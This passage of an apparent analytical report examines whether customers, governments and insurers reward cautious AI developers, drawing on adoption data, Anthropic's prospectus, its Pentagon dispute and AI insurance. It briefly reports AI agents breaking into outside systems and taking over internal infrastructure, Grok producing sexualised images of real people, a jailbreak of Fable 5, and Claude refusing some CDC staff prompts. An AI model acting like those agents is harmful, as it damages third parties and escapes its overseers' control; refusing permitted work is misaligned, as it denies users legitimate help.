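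None of these surveys required buyers to make trade-offs. Researchers could test this better by offering managers pairs of AI services that differ in price, performance and safety certification, then estimating from their choices how much they value a certificate. The simulated market in *When Life Gives You AI* did require people to choose, but its badges described the systems' accuracy, not how careful their developers had been.

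Individuals can also distrust a product and use it anyway. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a poll of 1,501 people, run with Morning Consult in May. Morning Consult's co-founder, Kyle Dropp, concluded that Americans were using AI for decisions about health, money and the law even though "trust hasn’t caught up to usage".

### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

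Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third. The first-quarter figure alone exceeded revenue for all of 2025, which was nearly $4.6 billion according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use the models. Sacra, a research firm, reports that the nearly 12,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of revenue in the year to September. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

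A reputation for caution could persuade a company to try Claude, and perhaps to trust it with more work later. But a ninefold increase in spending suggests customers had found something the models did well.

Anthropic's five largest customers together supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Those five companies' reasons for choosing Anthropic therefore matter more to its income than the reasons of tens of millions of individuals.

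Claude has also become much easier to buy. Customers of Google, Amazon and Microsoft can add it to their existing cloud accounts, according to Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*. The cloud companies keep a fee, and such fees account for most of the rise in Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships, from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Some of the growth that people credit to Anthropic's reputation may come from this sales network.

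It is unclear whether Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives a run rate of $68 billion. Some press reports put OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026 at about $50 billion, and others put it at nearly $70 billion. Axios reported the higher figure in late September, citing unnamed sources. The comparison is harder because Anthropic reports revenue before deducting its partners' share. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), this inflates Anthropic's figures relative to those of competitors that deduct it.

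### How much coding explains

Demand for coding tools is the main rival explanation for Anthropic's growth. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) credits much of that growth to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software with little supervision. At Uber, the share of engineers using such tools rose from 32% to 84% within months. The company spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and another coding tool, Cursor.

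Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) cites an estimate that two coding tools, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, already supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's roughly $5 billion run rate in 2025. Their makers resell AI to programmers, who would soon notice if the code got worse.

Ramp's spending records support the same conclusion. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist and compiles its monthly AI Index. Ramp is not entirely independent of Anthropic. Several investors own shares in both, and one of them, Coatue, helped write Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). However, Kharazian has often published findings unfavourable to Anthropic.

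Only 20% of managers at the largest companies told Morning Consult that their organisation had approved or was using Claude, compared with 73% for Microsoft Copilot, 47% for Google's Gemini and 44% for ChatGPT Enterprise. If a reputation for caution made it easier to pass a customer's legal review, Claude should do best at these companies, where the review is most thorough. But Microsoft and Google already sold office software to many of them, an advantage unrelated to safety, and some managers may not know that their programmers reach Claude through a cloud account.

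According to Ramp, Anthropic led OpenAI in software, finance and professional services in March 2026, and OpenAI led in every other sector. Anthropic's lead in finance could be due to its caution or its appeal to programmers, since banks are cautious buyers and also employ many programmers.

Coding ability may not fully explain the demand for Claude. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes Claude Code and OpenAI's rival, Codex, as roughly comparable, with Codex cheaper and arguably better on some tests. Yet Anthropic had more demand than it had the computing power to serve. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool" and that choosing it had become partly a statement of identity.

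Customers were apparently paying more because of something the tests did not measure. It could have been trust in Anthropic, better results on real work, or the habits of engineers who had used Claude first.

### The data-retention rule on Claude Fable 5

Safeguards may have cost Anthropic sales of Claude Fable 5, which it released in the summer of 2026. Some business customers had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. For Fable 5, Anthropic kept their prompts for 30 days, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*. The model also came with classifiers, separate AI models that look for misuse. Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, so customers did not always get the model they had chosen.

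Storing prompts can help a developer notice misuse that only becomes apparent over many requests, but it also leaves a customer's confidential material on someone else's computers for a month. A rule that protects the public can therefore make the product riskier for the customer, and large buyers say data handling is one of their top concerns. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), a note from a firm that advises technology buyers, treated data retention as one of the main issues in the launch.

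Businesses used Fable 5 less than Ramp had expected. In its first month, it made up 6% of the tokens (the units of text developers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI.

Ramp blames Fable's price, which was about twice Sol's, and does not mention data retention. The blogger Simon Willison also thought cost had made Fable less popular. Willison (2026) quoted a breakdown in which 8% of July spending on Anthropic's models went to Fable and 28% to Opus 4.8. By contrast, thezvi lists Fable's data-retention problems among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter and notes that the prospectus discusses them.

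Price would put off all kinds of customers, whereas the retention rule would mainly put off those who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Comparing customers who had this arrangement with those who didn't would show how much each factor mattered, but Ramp's figures do not separate them. Anthropic probably lost some sales because of the rule, since it thought the problem worth raising with investors, but price is the better-supported explanation for most of the shortfall.

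The slow start is also some evidence against the claim that markets pay for capability. Ramp called Fable 5 the best-performing model available, but most businesses still decided that a cheaper model was good enough.

### What Ramp's monthly figures can reveal

Customers who disliked something a developer did could easily leave, since many already paid for an alternative. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of businesses that paid either Anthropic or OpenAI paid both.

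The table shows the share of American businesses in Ramp's records that paid each company.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | about 35% | Dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models become public |
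| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | Both companies cut prices |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | New models from both companies |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

The figures for June onwards are not comparable with the earlier ones. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) says OpenAI's share barely changed in June, so the published figures would mean it jumped seven points in May after months of decline. Ramp most likely revised its method or sample.

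The index covers more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026) and counts a business as a developer's customer if it pays that developer anything during the month. It does not measure how much those businesses use a model or spend on it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out. A company that paid both developers could therefore move nearly all its work from one to the other without affecting the table. The table would show a mass departure, but it could miss a reaction among the customers who spend the most. By Ramp's count, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

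### The Grok image scandal

xAI faced a scandal in January 2026 because its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people, some of them children, at users' request. Most of the victims had no part in buying the product. An AI catastrophe would also harm people who hadn't bought the product, though on a much larger scale.

There is no sign that business customers punished xAI. Its share held steady at just under 2% in February, according to Ramp, then rose to 4% in July and 6.3% in October. That month, Kharazian called xAI, by then part of SpaceX, the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's records. At least some of this growth came from new products. Kharazian credits progress in coding and the popularity of an AI agent, Grok Bot.

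xAI had few business customers to lose in January. Those customers also had little use for an image tool on a social network, and Ramp's data do not show whether members of the public stopped using it. The later growth is more informative, because companies that began paying xAI in the autumn could have known about the scandal and still signed up. The Future of Life Institute had also given xAI an F for safety. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that Mistral, which also got an F, had less than 1% of businesses as customers, so customers evidently chose between the two on other grounds.

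### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The public's response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that some customers reward a developer for restraint. Anthropic refused the department's terms in early 2026, and OpenAI agreed to supply the department instead. Code Mastery Centre's *Anthropic's Rise* (2026), a blog post, reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate on one day, and that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store. The singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz said publicly that they had started using Claude.

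These people seem to have objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, or at least to have liked a company that took a stand. They were not protecting themselves from a faulty product, so they are a counterexample to the view that customers never reward a company for protecting others. But changing apps took almost no effort or money, and Anthropic's refusal was far easier to understand than a weapons test.

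A large percentage rise in uninstalls can involve only a small share of users. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes an app on a given day, quadrupling that rate would remove an extra 0.15% of users that day. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to VentureBeat, so most people evidently stayed. OpenAI had also begun showing ads in ChatGPT in February, which gave users another reason to leave.

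Anthropic's share among businesses rose by 6.3 points in March, its largest monthly gain since Ramp began counting. On 6 March, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the government was carrying out its threat against the company. Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". The gain is good evidence that the designation did not frighten many of them away, but it does not show that the refusal attracted them.

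Anthropic was already growing quickly. Its share had risen by 4.9 points in February, and it rose by 3.8 in April. If March had only matched February, the share would have been 29.3% instead of 30.6%, so the extra gain was about 1.3 points. Part of February's gain might also have come from the dispute. However, new customers had begun to move months before it. *The Great AI Switching*, by jingwho, uses Ramp's data and finds that OpenAI's share of companies buying AI for the first time fell from 77% to 68% in September 2025 alone.

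The dispute could also have helped Anthropic later, which these figures do not capture. Anthropic says in its prospectus that individuals who like Claude recommend it at work, and The New Republic (2026) quotes the company's description of them as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". Some people who installed Claude in protest may have introduced it to their employers months later, after they had also learned how well it did their work.

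### The break-ins of July 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July should have severely tested OpenAI's reputation. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* later reported that the agents had taken over some of OpenAI's internal infrastructure weeks before the attack.

OpenAI nevertheless kept its business customers. Its share rose from 39.5% in June to 39.7% in July and 39.8% in August. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, took Ramp's data in August as a sign that the market was moving back towards OpenAI, although Anthropic's share rose slightly faster in both months.

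The attack may have slightly slowed OpenAI's growth. In August its share rose only 0.09 points, while overall AI adoption rose 0.40. But its share had fallen slightly in June, before the attack. In September it rose 1.12 points, its largest monthly gain since the attack, just after OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. If some customers were staying away, a better model may have been enough to bring them in.

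Reports of OpenAI's autumn run rate differ by nearly $20 billion, far more than any plausible effect of the break-in, so they do not help settle the matter.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during evaluations that it had set up wrongly. Because Anthropic sells itself on safety, customers might judge it more harshly for this than they would another company. Its share of businesses grew by 1.1 points in July, 0.34 in August, 0.25 in September and 1.1 in October.

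That pattern would fit a two-month penalty, but also several other explanations. AI adoption was slowing generally. Prices were also falling, which helps explain why, according to Ramp, total spending on tokens barely grew in August and September even though businesses used more of them. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from about 150% in the second quarter to less than 50% in the third, which thezvi blames partly on customers' dislike of several Opus models and on competition from Astra. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in late September, which could account for October's recovery.

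Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't help isolate the effect of an incident, because both companies had one in the same month. Customers alarmed by OpenAI's agents in mid-July had a reason to move to Anthropic for only about two weeks before they learned that Anthropic's models had done something similar. Some may have concluded that all the leading developers were equally risky and stayed where they were.

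The victims were also other organisations. Neither incident leaked customers' data or disrupted the service they were paying for, so a bank that used GPT-5.6 or Claude was not immediately worse off. Product failures seem to bother customers more. In spring 2026, Claude's users complained about frequent outages, usage limits and declining quality, and VentureBeat listed these among the main threats to Anthropic's lead.

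## How governments have treated cautious developers

A government has more reason than a bank to value safety from catastrophic risks, but it also has more power over a supplier it dislikes. Besides taking its business elsewhere, as a bank could, it can forbid other companies to deal with the supplier or restrict who may use its product, and the US government did both to Anthropic in 2026.

### The defence contracts and Anthropic's two limits

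American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That summer it also made agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

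Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk before the dispute, and that government customers had consistently praised Claude's performance.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

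Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, a label that governments normally keep for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

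### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's first argument was that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights, within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

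The second argument was about reliability. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael also said Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called for permission when it needed them, which would be difficult during a battle.

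In November Michael added a third argument. He told CNBC that many Pentagon suppliers develop weapons and that Anthropic's terms stopped them from using Claude for that work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the terms also ruled out battlefield management.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it could not accept the limits.

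On the risk of sabotage, Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivering it. The government did not rebut this evidence and backed away from its claim of a "backdoor". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

The Pentagon still had reason to worry about reliability, because it will want newer models and Anthropic decides how to train each one. But OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their own models, so this worry does not explain why only Anthropic received the label. The argument about authority does, because Anthropic was the supplier that refused the contract term. That argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to tell private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

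### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no real basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no proper chance to respond.

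Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract talks to say "I think we are very close here". This is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not believe Anthropic would sabotage its systems.

In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. That designation rests on a 2018 supply-chain security law, which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as accepting Anthropic's "noble intentions" but ruling that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

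Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the designation also makes restraint riskier for OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The appeal ruling covers work for the Defense Department, including work by its contractors, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and the administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse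 expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### The money at stake

The lost agreement was small for Anthropic, worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in the agreement's full $200 million roughly every 26 hours.

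The order to contractors put far more revenue at risk than the Pentagon agreement itself. Anthropic told the California district court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. It estimated the loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could have earned in a year from the agreement.

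A loss of $3 billion would be about 16% of a year's revenue at the rate of the first quarter, when Anthropic made the estimate. It would be 6% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, which will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

Anthropic probably lost less than it feared. Lin suspended the measures in her case on 26 March, less than a month after they began, and only the narrower ban on Pentagon work is still in force. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about the dispute, but the company named few that left. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic still says the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* stresses that this is the company's own estimate,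 which no court has confirmed.

The dispute also won Anthropic some consumers, but the company told investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports its warning that customers might delay buying, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. A customer that admires Anthropic's position may still avoid Claude if it hopes to sell to the Pentagon. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in its note on the appeal ruling, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), tells government contractors that relying on Anthropic's models exposes them to legal risk and disruption.

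### Whether governments have penalised testing or delay

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what a customer could do with Claude and, if Lin is right, for saying so in public. It did not object to how thoroughly Anthropic tested its models or how long the company took to release them, and no government appears to have penalised a developer for either. Critics who cite the dispute as proof that safety work loses government business therefore conflate limits on use with careful testing and release, which officials treated differently.

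Safeguards inside the model are a harder case. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They were using the commercial version, which has stronger safeguards than the one for national security agencies. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

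The D.C. Circuit accepted Claude's refusals at one agency as part of the evidence that the model might be unreliable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A safeguard that stops an amateur from getting help with a pathogen may also stop a government scientist who studies it. A developer can reduce this problem by giving trusted users a version that refuses less often, as Anthropic did for the military.

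### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models for nearly the opposite reason. It was worried that the safeguards were too weak.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models use the same underlying technology, but Mythos has fewer restrictions and is meant for specialised users. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

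The order followed a warning from Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it.

Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said other models already on sale behaved the same way. At least one security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research and not a jailbreak. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The government did not publish its letter, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether Anthropic had been careless.

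In late June the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look harder for security risks, work with officials on security for future models, and tell the government about malicious use. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

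A regulator that can take a product off the market gives developers a selfish reason to test for dangers that customers would ignore. It can affect a developer's income within a day, much faster than reputation can. But if other models did have the same weakness, the department punished Anthropic for a fault it shared with its rivals.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials quicker to act against it, though there is no direct evidence of that. But they also asked OpenAI that month to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners first, according to The AZB. OpenAI had to accept some delay because the government wanted more caution.

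### Official access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April gave it a way to resume working with the government. Anthropic briefed senior officials before offering the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it that month. NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services weeks earlier, after Trump's order.

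Officials probably wanted Mythos because it was good at finding security flaws. In May, Michael called it "a separate national security moment" and mentioned its ability to find and repair such flaws, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's caution still helped, because holding back a general release gave agencies time to use the model for defence before attackers could get it.

Anthropic's gain from this is less clear. The company told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House on 17 April. Any goodwill did not prevent the export controls, which followed eight weeks later.

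### Procurement rules and voluntary agreements

American procurement rules already reward product safety, mostly through pass-or-fail tests. Anthropic had to pass checks on how it protects information before the Pentagon could put Claude on its systems, and in June 2025 Claude gained the highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified work. A developer gets no extra credit for studying more thoroughly whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and Hegseth's January order counts against developers that limit lawful uses.

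Testing agreements with governments offer a weaker reward. Developers gain advice from specialists, some of whom know about threats that are not public. But a developer can hardly use these agreements to show that it is more careful than its main rivals, because its rivals have signed them too. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute at the same time, in August 2024. Britain has also signed broader agreements on using AI in public services with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

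The European Union offers a more definite benefit to developers that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and regulators promise them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The European Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

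Fines under this part of the act can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest fine in Illinois's audit law. If Europe is willing to impose large fines, even a modest reduction could save a company more than a good deal of testing costs.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

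The list of signatories is a poor guide to which developers are careful. Mistral and xAI both accepted the safety chapter but received an F from the Future of Life Institute in 2026, while Meta, which did not sign, received a D+. Careful and careless companies get the same initial benefit from the code for accepting its duties. Only later enforcement can distinguish them, by penalising those that break their promises.

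### Why governments are several kinds of buyer

Within six months, the American government banned Claude because Anthropic would not loosen its limits, sought access to Mythos, and restricted Fable because its safeguards seemed too weak. These actions make more sense as the choices of officials with different jobs than as those of a single customer. The Pentagon wanted control over a tool it had bought, agencies that defend computer systems wanted the most capable model, and the Commerce Department wanted to keep dangerous abilities away from foreign users.

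Even the Pentagon acted inconsistently. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the contract talks had collapsed, while it was still phasing out Claude.

A cautious developer cannot expect a single response from governments. Strong safeguards against outsiders may help it with a regulator, and secure handling of data helps it with almost any government customer. If it limits what customers may do, it is likely to lose business from armies and intelligence services.

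But a political leader can make these separate buyers act together. Trump's order in February came out of a dispute with one department over weapons and surveillance. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had not been involved in the dispute, were also cutting off Claude.

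## Whether insurers charge careful developers less

Insurers profit when premiums exceed claims, so they have a reason to find out which customers are likely to cause harm and charge them more. Because they may also have to pay for harm to third parties, they could reward developers for reducing catastrophic risk as well as for making safe products. But so far insurers have mostly excluded AI from coverage or sold small policies, and none appears to advertise a discount for using a careful developer's models.

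### How insurance could reward care

Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, and $2 million of extra testing would halve that. Without insurance, it would do the testing, because it would save $5 million. If it buys full cover at a fixed price, the $5 million saving would go to the insurer, so the developer has no reason to pay for the testing. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer that can observe the testing can restore the incentive by taking, say, $4 million off the premium of any developer that does it.

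*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other tools insurers can use. They can make customers pay part of each loss, monitor them, refuse to cover firms that ignore safety rules, and reject claims from firms that broke the terms of their policy. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that could profit from demand for AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the research.

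A developer can insure itself against lawsuits over harm its models cause, and a careful one could save on its premiums. A business that uses a model can also insure itself against the model's mistakes. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, describes several costly errors, including a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented and the airline had to honour. The developer gains from a business customer's policy only if the insurer charges less to businesses that use the developer's models and those businesses prefer the models because of the saving.

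### The spread of AI exclusions

Most insured AI risk still falls under ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Aon, an insurance broker, puts the share above 90%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An insurer that covers AI without having considered it is unlikely to have charged careful users less.

Insurers have begun to withdraw silent cover. Verisk writes the standard policy wording that most American business insurers use, and in January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

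- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that deals with a company's products and completed work.

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, proposed a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that contain it. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions, and a spokesman later said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

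By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, so this number does not measure how many businesses have lost cover. Other insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

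Verisk's exclusions apply regardless of who made the model. A company whose policy contains the broadest exclusion loses the same cover whether it uses Claude or Grok, so its insurance gives it no reason to choose the more careful developer.

Insurers also worry that many claims could arrive at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims together. For example, an insurer covering 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and always suffer losses together, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. A careful developer with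 most of the market could therefore worry an insurer more than a careless developer with few customers.

### What specialist insurers examine

A few companies sell policies written for AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to a limit of $50 million. It insures companies that design models and companies that use them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a model for vulnerabilities before offering cover and checks whether the customer manages risk in line with international standards. It avoids medical diagnosis and mental health applications. EconoFact notes that most of the new policies are narrow and that older policies may already have covered many of the same risks.

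AIUC built its insurance around AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as issuing refunds. One of the company's founders, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among its investors.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes how its certification works. Accredited outside auditors check a company's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests and then decides whether to issue a certificate. At least every three months, outside experts must test whether the company's AI agent invents facts, produces harmful output or misuses the software it can operate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice products, obtained insurance for its agents through this certification, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

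Nearly all the requirements concern product safety. Two deal with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for these AIUC suggests the model developer's own test results as the main evidence. This gives companies that build agents a reason to choose a developer that runs such tests and shares the results. But the requirements set no pass mark, so a developer gains little by scoring higher on the tests than its rivals.

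AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and offers insurance to companies that earn them. Critics compare this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed.

### Whether the choice of developer changes the price

No insurer appears to have published a price, discount or condition that favours one developer's models over another's. Insurers seldom publish what they charge businesses, so some may offer such terms privately.

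Some published conditions depend on the model, but they don't rank developers. AIUC-1 requires a company to check how its model supplier handles data, security and legal compliance. AIUC recommends reassessing an agent when its model or developer changes. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, so a business could lose its cover by switching to another, even a safer one. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out every frontier developer's models.

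AIUC gives a good reason for looking beyond the developer: tests of a model alone cannot show whether a company has set up its agent safely. An agent that can refund no more than $50 without approval is a much smaller risk than one that can empty a bank account, even if both run on Claude.

A discount would also be small compared with the price of the model. Suppose a firm spends $5 million a year on a model and buys $10 million of insurance cover at a premium rate of 2%, or $200,000 a year. If the insurer charges 1.5% because the firm uses a careful developer's model, the firm saves $50,000 a year, or 1% of what it spends on the model.

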